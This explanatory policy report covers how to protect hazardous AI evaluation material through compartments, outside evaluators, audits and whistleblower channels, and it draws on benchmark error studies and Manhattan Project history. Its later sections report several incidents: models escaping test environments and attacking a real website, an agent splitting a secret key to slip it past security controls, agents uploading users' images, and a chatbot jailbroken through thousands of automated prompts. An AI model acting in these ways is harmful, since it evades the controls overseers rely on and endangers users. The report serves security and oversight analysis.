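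At level 3, the virology tests have their own codeword, and the engineer's login will not open them. The person responsible for the compartment has to authorise any transfer, and a member of that compartment writes the summary. The summary goes through a logged channel, labelled with its source. If the two compartments have never exchanged anything before, the monitoring software raises an alert. An insider who asked several compartments for summaries would leave a record of the requests.

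At level 4, two members of the virology compartment have to approve the transfer. The summary is re-encrypted with a different set of keys, and the engineer's copy carries its own hidden mark. If the engineer quotes the summary in a design document, the operating system applies the same export limits to that document. If the text later appears on the internet, the company can work out which transfer it came from, who received it and when.

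The engineer reads much the same summary in all three cases. The higher levels make it harder for a colleague to send too much and easier to find out who did.

Even with the virology removed, the summary describes a hole in the safeguards, and an outsider who read it could use that hole to get help from the live model until the engineer fixes the safeguards. The summary therefore needs its own grade, which might be quite high for the few days before the repair and low afterwards.

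To find out whether the repair works, the engineer can send the new filter into the compartment, where a member runs it against the original question and reports whether it blocks the answer. Cleared government testers could use the same method with a company's uncleared engineers. This takes time from the few people on the list, though, and a pass or fail result will not be enough if the engineer needs many examples to train a filter. The company may then have to add the engineer to the compartment.

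### Outside evaluators

Much testing takes place outside the developer, so a graded scheme has to work between organisations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out controls for that situation. The study was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and published in May. It draws on 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in the terms on which outsiders test its models, though the study states that its views are not necessarily Google's. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and deals with evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government evaluators.

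Hurel and colleagues list the kinds of access an evaluator might have, from querying a model to changing its weights, and rate how much each contributes to various security risks. One row covers evaluation data and results.

| Risk | Rating for evaluation data and results | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods could get out |
| Reconstruction of the model's capabilities | Medium | The data shows what the model can do and how it is developing |
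| Bypass of safeguards | Medium | Results show known weaknesses and defences |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker could obtain logins to the testing system |
| Manipulation of the model | Low | The data shows what the model can do and how it is developing |
| Weaponisation | Low | Threat models could help an attacker choose targets |
| Model theft; access that outlasts the agreement | Not applicable | None |

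The low rating for weaponisation is not evidence that leaked test items are fairly harmless. Hurel and colleagues use "weaponisation" for an attacker who applies a model's abilities to cause harm, such as a criminal who automates hacking with a chatbot. They did not rate what someone could do with the scoring guide itself. Their ratings also measure how much a kind of access contributes to a risk, not how bad the result would be. "High" means that the access is a main route to the problem, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. They call all the ratings indicative and open to revision.

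The study also places threat models awkwardly. In the matrix they help to explain the row for evaluation data, which covers the two shallower depths of access, but elsewhere the study reserves them for evaluators with the deepest access, who can see everything inside the model. An evaluator with access to scores alone would therefore hold less than the row implies, and one with the full threat model might deserve a higher rating than the row gives.

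The high rating for accidental exposure is easier to apply to hazardous test items, because a careless evaluator can lose a scoring guide in the same way as any other file. In one example from Hurel and colleagues, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network. In another, a contractor left open an online folder with guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's AI. Neither case involved weapons-relevant tests, and Hurel and colleagues report no evidence that anyone misused the folder, but both show how a developer can lose control of material once another organisation has a copy.

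The study proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent accidents, it recommends secure computing environments, software that detects data leaks, staff training, and a duty to report incidents. To prevent theft, it recommends recorded sessions, security screening of evaluators' staff, rules for storing and keeping transcripts, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Logins should expire automatically when the work ends, and evaluators should pass a security assessment before they receive access. For dangerous capabilities, Hurel and colleagues suggest tiers of access that depend on an evaluator's "clearance or scope of evaluation". Under that wording, a developer could judge an evaluator by the task, without requiring a state clearance. They also want evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use abilities within a fixed number of hours.

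The study makes the developer solely responsible for every technical control and for approving need-to-know access, and the developer and evaluator share responsibility for everything else. This makes sense when the developer's model is what needs protecting, but less sense when an outside firm wrote the virology test and the developer is asking for a copy. The firm would then have to decide which of the developer's staff may see its scoring guides, and it would need the power to refuse access.

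### What the European code and the industry ask for

European rules already let companies choose their security according to the threat. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) set a "Security Goal", and the measures they need depend on it, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says companies must specify which attackers they intend to keep out and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. Staff must learn to recognise and report insider threats, and companies must set up isolated computing environments.

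The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the binding rules of the EU's AI Act. It also gives companies a reason to let more people use their models, because signatories promise independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources to do their work. Hurel and colleagues point out that this can include access to versions of the model without safeguards, but nobody has settled how much access is enough.

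The background checks apply to people with access to model weights, and many people who handle hazardous test items have no such access. An engineer who retrains a model to test its limits would probably need a check, but a virologist who writes questions for a contractor probably would not, even though the virologist may know more that is useful to an attacker. A company could choose to check the virologist too, and a graded scheme would require it to do so for the most hazardous items.

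The Frontier Model Forum based *Foundational Security Practices* on its members' published material and conversations with their security staff. The brief recommends that companies give each person only the access their job requires, label sensitive information, keep access records up to date, watch for unusual behaviour, and train staff to notice insider threats. It also recommends "quorum-based access", in which two or more administrators must cooperate on any task critical to security. Some developers already require two people to authorise access to model weights. The same rule would suit a compartment's membership list, because one dishonest or careless administrator could otherwise add anyone to it.

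In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to write clear policies on what outside testers may do with the model. It describes all its advice as a starting point that may not apply to every firm. Like the European code, the brief deals mainly with protecting models, so a company that followed both closely could still have a virology scoring guide in a folder that half its research staff can open.

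### Who decides how hazardous an item is

RAND's researchers leave each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive. This is reasonable for a training recipe, because the company bears most of the loss if a rival steals it. But if a scoring guide helps someone make a weapon, other people are harmed. The company pays for strict controls and gets little of the benefit, so it has a reason to rate items as less sensitive than they are. Kelly describes a similar problem in the technology industry, where he thinks security has not kept up with the value of the work and business pressure limits what companies will spend on it.

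A company can also grade items too strictly. If it restricted the details of a test in which its model did badly, it would keep them from critics as well as terrorists, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted out of caution or embarrassment.

Some grading errors would be honest mistakes. Ten questions that are dull on their own may together reveal which step in a process the team considers most difficult, which comes close to revealing the threat model, and someone who grades each question separately would miss this. A team without access to secret intelligence could also give a low grade to the most dangerous item in the set.

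Grades also have to mean the same thing in different organisations. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access, and described decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. If a firm supplies the same test to five developers, one might keep the scoring guide in a locked compartment while another keeps it on an ordinary shared drive. Graded controls therefore need a common scale, and contracts that require every recipient of an item to protect it at the level its author chose.

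Government specialists could help set that scale without requiring security clearance for everyone who uses it. The US nuclear agency set a precedent when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. For biology, officials with access to intelligence could tell developers which kinds of question belong in the top grade and let them sort their own material. Developers would still have to trust a list without seeing the reasons behind it, and officials would have to word it so that it did not become a guide to the most dangerous topics.

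## The case for wide access and outside checking

Critics of tight restriction argue that it also keeps out people who might have noticed a mistake, asked an awkward question or reported a problem, so the test gets worse and outsiders have less reason to believe the result. For example, five developers could all guard a virology scoring guide at exactly the level its author chose and still be marking models against a wrong answer. Few of these critics want to publish the most hazardous items.

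### How wrong answers survive

If each expert who reads a faulty test question independently has a 30% chance of noticing the fault, one reader will miss it 70% of the time, three readers will all miss it about a third of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3% of the time. Critics dislike short access lists for this reason, though the 30% here is an invented figure.

Two prominent tests offer some evidence, but only about what tends to happen to very hard questions written by experts, because neither test contains weapons material.

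*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 public questions across many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the project and barred questions about weapons of mass destruction. One to three experts reviewed each question, and the organisers invited the public to report faults after release.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers with the agent and independent experts. A forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), quotes its finding that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the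 number of questions as 321 and reports that the literature supported about half the answers, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, and FutureHouse pointed out that it may not be a gas.

FutureHouse blamed how the organisers built the set. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Question writers also had to show that leading models got their questions wrong. That filter finds hard questions, but it also lets in questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. An evaluation team could end up with the same errors if it discards every question that current models answer easily.

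The organisers responded with their own expert review of a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18% of the questions. The figure rose to 25% when one reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as doubtful. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

A later, larger check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It used outside specialists and repeated attempts by several AI models, and in-house experts made the final decisions. The team works at Alibaba, which makes its own language models. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. A revision could be a clearer question or a repaired explanation, so these numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

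When Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the old and new versions, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. A faulty answer key that lowers a knowledgeable model's score is worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, because a developer may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

### A private set with the same trouble

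FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*), and Epoch's staff began a human review. Epoch released the repaired set in June, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

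Outsiders played little part in finding the faults. Only 12 problems in the repaired set are public. OpenAI, which funded the work, had access to all 290 private problems in the three lower tiers and solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Yet Epoch attributes most of the flags to its own review. It had also caught occasional faults while scoring models, including two described in its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

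Even the public FrontierMath examples got little scrutiny. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first published sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. The essay's author, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, spotted the error in five minutes. The problem had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had told Epoch. The mathematician who wrote the problem accepted the correction but thought the intended meaning was clear enough for models to follow.

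In both cases, systematic work by experts and software found most of the errors. Publication alone had not exposed them in *Humanity's Last Exam*, which had been public for about six months, with rewards for people who reported faults, when FutureHouse published its count. But because the exam was public, FutureHouse could check it without the organisers' permission, and it had a reason to do so, since its own product was losing marks. Epoch deserves credit for correcting its own figure, but if it had kept quoting 7%, no outsider could have shown that the figure was wrong.

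Because Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge, other researchers could check its biology questions for shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that models could answer roughly a third of the questions from the answer choices alone. A flaw like this makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Users of a closed test would have to rely on its owner to find and disclose such a flaw.

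Defenders of restriction can reasonably reply that teams should pay for more vetted reviewers. A team could ask three virologists from different institutions to answer each question without seeing the key, then investigate every disagreement. It could also run an AI-assisted review on a secure machine inside the compartment, much as Epoch reviewed problems that it never published. A payment for each confirmed error would give reviewers the motive that FutureHouse had. Vetting would deter some suitable people, and each extra reader would leave knowing the answers. Still, three careful readers are probably more useful than a thousand who never work through the questions, and the FrontierMath sample suggests that many public readers don't work through them.

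### What a secret score is worth to outsiders

Even when a test is run correctly, outsiders may be unable to interpret the score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that a score of 60% would be hard to interpret without seeing which problems the model had solved. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, but Epoch measured 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, explained in the comments that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could.

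Glazer also doubted whether keeping the problems private was worth the effort of finding other ways to explain the scores. He suggested collecting 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once, and then publishing them. This approach would suit mathematics but not virology, where published answers would stay useful to an attacker.

Readers of a report on an AI model's weapons-relevant abilities depend heavily on its description of the test methods, and McCaslin and colleagues find that model reports frequently leave out basic details. They also worry that some developers report results only for models with safeguards on, which makes the models look safer than they would be if someone defeated the safeguards. To show what companies sometimes do with evidence that outsiders can't check, they cite Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests and Merck, which obscured the heart risks of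 its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies can have a motive and an opportunity to mislead, but they aren't evidence that any AI developer has falsified a biology test.

The proposed remedy is a published statement from an independent body that has seen the withheld details. This helps only if the body has examined them closely. An official who reads a summary of 200 questions can confirm that the company has a procedure, but not whether the questions are any good. A virologist could judge that by trying 20 of them, chosen by the official rather than the company.

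### A few days with the model

Outside evaluators often get too little access even without stricter secrecy rules. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that developers often limit evaluators to sending questions and reading answers, disclose little about how they built the model, and allow days rather than weeks for testing. In 2025, Anthropic gave the UK institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

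Each limit on evaluators' access can make a dangerous model look safe. If evaluators can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, they can measure its knowledge more precisely than from a handful of answers. If they can retrain the model, they may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Details of the developer's tests show them what the developer has not tested. With more time, they can repair a broken test and run it again, or build a new one for that model. Better access can also prevent exaggerated alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gives a surprising result before they report it.

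The European code recognises three standards of "appropriate" access but does not specify how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they think match these standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the European code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
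| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access, including retraining | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative methods |

Advocates of wider access concede that it brings more risk. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters could learn how to defeat the filters, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Someone who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one developer's methods to another. The developer also has to find staff to run the security measures and answer questions.

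Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary safeguards from other industries would deal with most of this. Their list resembles the RUSI study's, but adds a single employee to coordinate each evaluation, and rooms where visitors read documents under escort. They reason by analogy and do not test these measures on AI evaluators. They also do not count how many dangerous abilities evaluators have missed because they lacked access. There are strong technical reasons to expect some misses, but the size of the problem is unknown.

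A strict need-to-know rule works when a manager can say in advance what information a task requires. When an outside evaluator is looking for something the developer overlooked, neither of them can say this in advance. Refusing every request that lacks a specific justification would mostly confine outside evaluators to problems the developer already suspects.

If an evaluator has five days with a model and vetting takes months, only people who already hold a clearance can take part. Developers and governments could solve this by vetting a standing pool of evaluators before a model is ready, then giving them wide access for a short period under the graded controls that RAND and RUSI describe. This would address much of the criticism if the pool is large enough and includes people the developer did not choose.

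### Auditors who see more and publish less

Independent auditing would go further than testing the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that companies cannot be trusted to check "their own homework". The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

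The proposal allows for a good deal of secrecy. A company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditors. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full one. For a biology test, a few auditors might read the scoring guides and transcripts, and everyone else would read their conclusions.

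Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and say the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit today could therefore confirm that a biology team followed its procedures, but probably could not prove that nobody had deleted an alarming transcript.

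The proposal's safeguards against lenient auditors include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. According to the proposal, developers can currently strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain from more audits. That interest doesn't weaken the argument against developers assessing themselves, but it is a reason to take the proposed independence rules seriously.

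Supporters of tight control can accept almost all of this, because letting an auditor into a reading room adds only one person to a compartment's access list. They would still prefer a single cleared auditor whom the government approves, while advocates of outside checking would want several, from rival organisations, with the right to publish a disagreement.

### Problems that stay inside the compartment

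People can report only what they are in a position to see. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant during the wartime atomic-bomb project. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and believed they were handling far too little to be dangerous. Secrecy had kept them from learning that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw how they were moving the liquid and raised the alarm. Feynman told the story decades later to entertain an audience, but it shows how secrecy can keep the people closest to a hazard from recognizing it.

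At an AI company, engineers who maintain safeguards might see only sanitized summaries from the biology team. If the summaries grew more reassuring while the test transcripts grew more worrying, the engineers would have no reason to object. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI developer, but a well-kept compartment would also hide such evidence.

Suppose a member of the biology team sees the transcripts and believes the company's public report left out the worst ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives that person the clearest way to report it. The act forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines to include expert-level help with a biological weapon. It protects employees who assess or manage these risks when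 they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The employee can usually leave the virology out of a report. A useful report might give the date of the test, the number of missing transcripts, the names of the files and the person who decided to omit them. An investigator could ask the company for the originals. A developer that redacts a document the act requires it to publish must keep the full version for five years. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report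 a suspected crime or other violation. It does not excuse breaking into files, so a colleague outside the compartment who only suspects a problem cannot safely open the files to check.

These protections have gaps for evaluation teams. California's act covers the developer's own risk staff, so a virologist who writes questions for a contractor would have to rely on more general laws. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now applies to breaches of the AI Act, also protects contractors and their staff. An anonymous channel does little to hide who reported a problem if only five people had access to the material. An attorney general's office may have nobody who can judge a virology transcript and nowhere safe to keep one.

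Government evaluators have fewer ways to report concerns when the material is classified. American federal employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to the press. British law generally protects workers who report dangers, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many unauthorised disclosures criminal, and in 2002 the House of Lords ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not defend himself by arguing that his disclosures served the public interest. An evaluator at the UK institute would have to keep a classified concern within authorised channels.

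Company rules have sometimes gone further than the law in discouraging staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and some feared losing their shares if they refused. It then dropped the practice, and later published a policy that offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may contact government agencies. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

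Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI that year shows how easily the facts become disputed. He says the company fired him for sharing a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers, after he had removed the parts he thought were sensitive. OpenAI considered this a leak, and denied that his warnings to the board about weak security led to his departure. If there had been a channel authorised to receive the full document, he would not have had to decide what to remove.

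Such a channel is the best reply supporters of compartments have. A company could authorise one person who does not answer to the evaluation team's managers to see every compartment, and agree in advance with a government institute on how that person would pass on hazardous items. Team members could then show somebody the actual transcript without leaking it. The channel would not help people who never see enough to become suspicious. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff. An auditor who interviewed both the biology team and the safeguards engineers could compare the transcripts one group holds with the summaries the other received.

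## Whether compartments contain hazardous test material

An access list protects a scoring guide only if the guide stays with the people on the list. Supporters of strict vetting point out that one member recruited by an adversary can take everything in the compartment. Critics of secrecy suspect that compartments keep out colleagues more reliably than thieves. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how well compartments can work under good conditions.

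### Forty people and ten compartments

Suppose 40 people work with a team's test material, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of leaking whatever they can see. If everyone can see everything, the chance that the whole set leaks in a given year is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

If the material is instead divided into ten parts, with four people reading each, any given part has about a 2% chance of leaking. The chance that some part leaks is still 18%, because each of the 40 people is as likely to leak as before, but each leak now exposes only a tenth of the material. The whole set would escape only if all ten parts leaked in the same year, and the chance of that is practically zero.

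Most teams also need people who know how the parts fit together. If the team adds three leads who can read everything, each part has seven readers and a 3.5% chance of leaking. The whole set has a 1.5% chance of leaking, because any one of the leads could leak all of it.

| Arrangement | A given part leaks | Some part leaks | The whole set leaks | Average number of parts leaked per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
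| All 40 see everything | 18% | 18% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Ten compartments of four | 2% | 18% | Practically zero | 0.2 |
| Ten compartments and three leads | 3.5% | 19% | 1.5% | 0.34 |

In this model, compartments make leaks smaller but not rarer. If each part contains a scoring guide that is dangerous on its own, compartments cut the average number of dangerous losses to about a ninth of what it would be without them, or about a fifth with the leads. If the parts are dangerous mostly in combination, as with dull questions that together reveal the threat model, the chance of losing the whole set matters more, and compartments reduce that chance much further.

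The calculation also suggests why a team too small to divide should still have a compartment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. If all 100 could open one folder and each had the same 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 39% a year. With four readers, it would be 2%.

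The 0.5% is an invented figure, and the model generously assumes that people leak independently, that a recruiter is no more likely to approach a lead than anyone else, and that nothing crosses between compartments. A foreign intelligence service would probably target the leads first. If that raised each lead's chance of leaking to 3%, the whole set would have a 9% chance of leaking, six times the figure in the table. A thief who stole the password of an administrator with access to every compartment would get everything.

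### What the Manhattan Project kept in

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves ran it on a need-to-know basis, and in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) he called compartments "the very heart of security". He thought need-to-know also made people more efficient by keeping them from meddling in other people's problems. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how officials also kept the project secret from nearly all of Congress, which was paying for it.

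Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, believed scientists had to talk to one another to solve the problem, so he held a regular colloquium at which scientific staff heard about work across the laboratory. Groves disliked this but accepted it, and relied on isolation, mail censorship and travel limits to keep secrets from leaving the site. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official wartime history, thought the colloquium did less to spread information than to give people a sense of common purpose. In the calculation, Los Alamos was close to a single compartment with hundreds of readers.

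Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. From late 1943 he worked in New York on one method of enriching uranium and passed on what he knew about it. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos and joined the theoretical division. By June 1945 he had given his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Michael Perrin, the British official who took down Fuchs's technical confession in 1950, recorded that Fuchs had grasped the full scale of the American programme only after he reached Los Alamos.

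Fuchs was as willing to spy in New York as in New Mexico, but in New York he had much less to give away. This is good evidence that limits on access reduce what a determined spy can take, although it comes from one man's career. Stricter rules at Los Alamos would not necessarily have stopped him, because he was doing calculations for the weapon itself and would have known a great deal about it under any rule that let him do his job. Advocates of clearance can point out that compartments protect least against the people whose work is most central.

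Other Soviet agents had less central jobs. David Greenglass was an army machinist who made parts in a Los Alamos workshop. He later testified that he learned what the laboratory was building from his wife, who had heard it from her brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent. The Soviet Union therefore already knew the secret that the compartments had kept from Greenglass. His sketches were much cruder than the description Fuchs supplied. George Koval, at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee, had a radiation-safety job that took him through much of the site. An evaluation team has similar jobs, such as maintaining the software that runs every test, and the people who do them may see as much as the leads even if nobody thinks of them as leads.

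The army's history of the Manhattan Project records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, compared with about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Compartments probably worked best against loose talk, because most of the people who talked knew very little. Neither Germany nor Japan appears to have learned how the bomb worked.

Compartments also created dangers, such as the risk of a chain reaction that Emilio Segrè noticed at Oak Ridge. Feynman said that he then went there to explain the physics, and that Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the officers in charge objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material behaved. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed, and the engineers began to redesign the plant. They were lucky that somebody who knew both the physics and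 the plant had visited, and that an officer on the spot could make an exception. An evaluation team could name in advance a person who can release a compartment's material in an emergency.

Feynman told a similar story about young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they invented better methods and worked through the night. He said they finished nine problems in three months, compared with three problems in the previous nine months. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and Feynman may have exaggerated. Still, people who mark transcripts without knowing the threat model might be held back in the same way.

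### When an attacker can rebuild the item

A compartment is of little use if an outsider can work out its contents without breaking in. The American government considered this in 1945 when deciding how much to publish about the atomic bomb in an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. Under one rule, Smyth could include a fact if about 15 competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

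Many hazardous test items would be easy to reproduce. A virologist who writes a troubleshooting question for an evaluation team usually draws on knowledge from before the contract, and could write a similar question the next day. Locking up the file can't contain that knowledge, but it can protect the selection of questions. Someone who stole the full set would learn which of the many problems known to virologists the team considers real obstacles to a weapon. The team's threat model, which the selection reveals, therefore deserves a compartment more than most of the individual questions do.

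The model under test can sometimes reproduce a test item as well. According to The Indian Express, a reporter visiting AISI watched four experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but gave a detailed answer after the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. Anyone who could repeat that attack on the public version would not need to steal the institute's transcript, or its scoring guide if the answer was correct.

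A team can decide how strongly to protect each question based partly on which models can answer it. If a freely downloadable model answers it well, the answer key is no longer much of a secret. If every model fails, the key contains help that an attacker cannot yet get from AI, so it deserves the strongest protection. A thief who wanted expert help would look for these answers, even though developers tend to find the models' failures reassuring.

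Restrictions on specialised software face the same difficulty. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether leading AI coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from published papers, and what that means for controlling access to them. The same day, it reported that removing certain data before training is an effective way to weaken dangerous abilities in open protein models, but cautioned that further training may undo this protection.

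### Copies at contractors

Compartments are harder to maintain when several organisations hold the same test. Suppose a small firm writes a virology test that only four of its staff can read, with a 2% chance of a leak each year. The firm then sells the test to five developers, and each lets four of its own people read it. If each group of four has the same independent risk, the yearly chance of a leak rises to about 11%, and the firm supervises only four of the 24 readers.

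Contractors have exposed developers' material several times in the past two years. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept instructions for client projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages about work for companies including Google, Meta and xAI, and Google had marked some of the pages confidential. The open folder of guidance for refining Anthropic's AI, one of the examples in the study by RUSI, also came to light that summer. In spring 2026, Mercor, which hires experts to produce training material for AI developers, confirmed that it was among the companies affected when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

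These cases mostly concerned training, and no public report lists weapons-relevant tests among the exposed material. But some of the same firms also write sensitive tests. Scale AI built DualChem, the private set of 600 chemistry questions, with the US testing center. It has run about 30 models on the questions, FedScoop reports.

Running a private test can also spread it. When a tester questions a model hosted on its developer's servers, both the questions and the model's answers end up there. The tester can avoid this by downloading the model, if the developer allows it. Otherwise, the tester can ask for a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, but has to trust the developer to honour it.

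A contractor's login can be as useful to an outsider as the contractor's files, because someone with access to a model could try to produce a transcript of dangerous answers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners, through a third party's access to the company's systems. The group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic launched the programme. As far as is publicly known, it gained use of the model but obtained no test items.

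Contractors also undermine the assumption that leaks are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real computer systems from environments that outside firms had built. Irregular, a security company that builds hacking tests, later said that its customers' disclosures stemmed from one fault in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In OpenAI's case, the supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet, and the made-up name of the target happened to match a real website, which the model attacked.

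These were escapes by models, but a contractor's misconfigured folder could expose several customers' test items in the same way, because their access lists may all depend on the same settings. SC Media's commentary recommends that contractors record the configuration of each test run so that they can later tell customers whether a fault affected them. A similar record of who held which version of a scoring guide, and on what system, would at least let the guide's author trace how far a leak had spread.

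### AI assistants as holders of access

Access lists have traditionally named people, but the internal AI assistants that worried RAND's experts may be able to read more of a company's files than any employee can. RAND's level 3 addresses this only if the software that enforces the compartments restricts the assistant as it would any other user.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo mostly by Apollo Research staff, argues that an AI model inside a government agency can have authorised access and cause harm, as a human insider can. Most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes that look for dangerous insiders may not cover AI models. The memo adds that a model without harmful goals can still disclose secrets by mistakenly putting information where it does not belong, which security officials call a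 spill.

The memo's examples of deliberate misconduct come mostly from staged experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently in ordinary use. They recommend hostile testing of models, which Apollo Research does, before agencies give them access. But incidents outside the laboratory lend weight to the concern about access. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to obtain another team's work. The agent got the key past security controls by splitting it into pieces. OpenAI also disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

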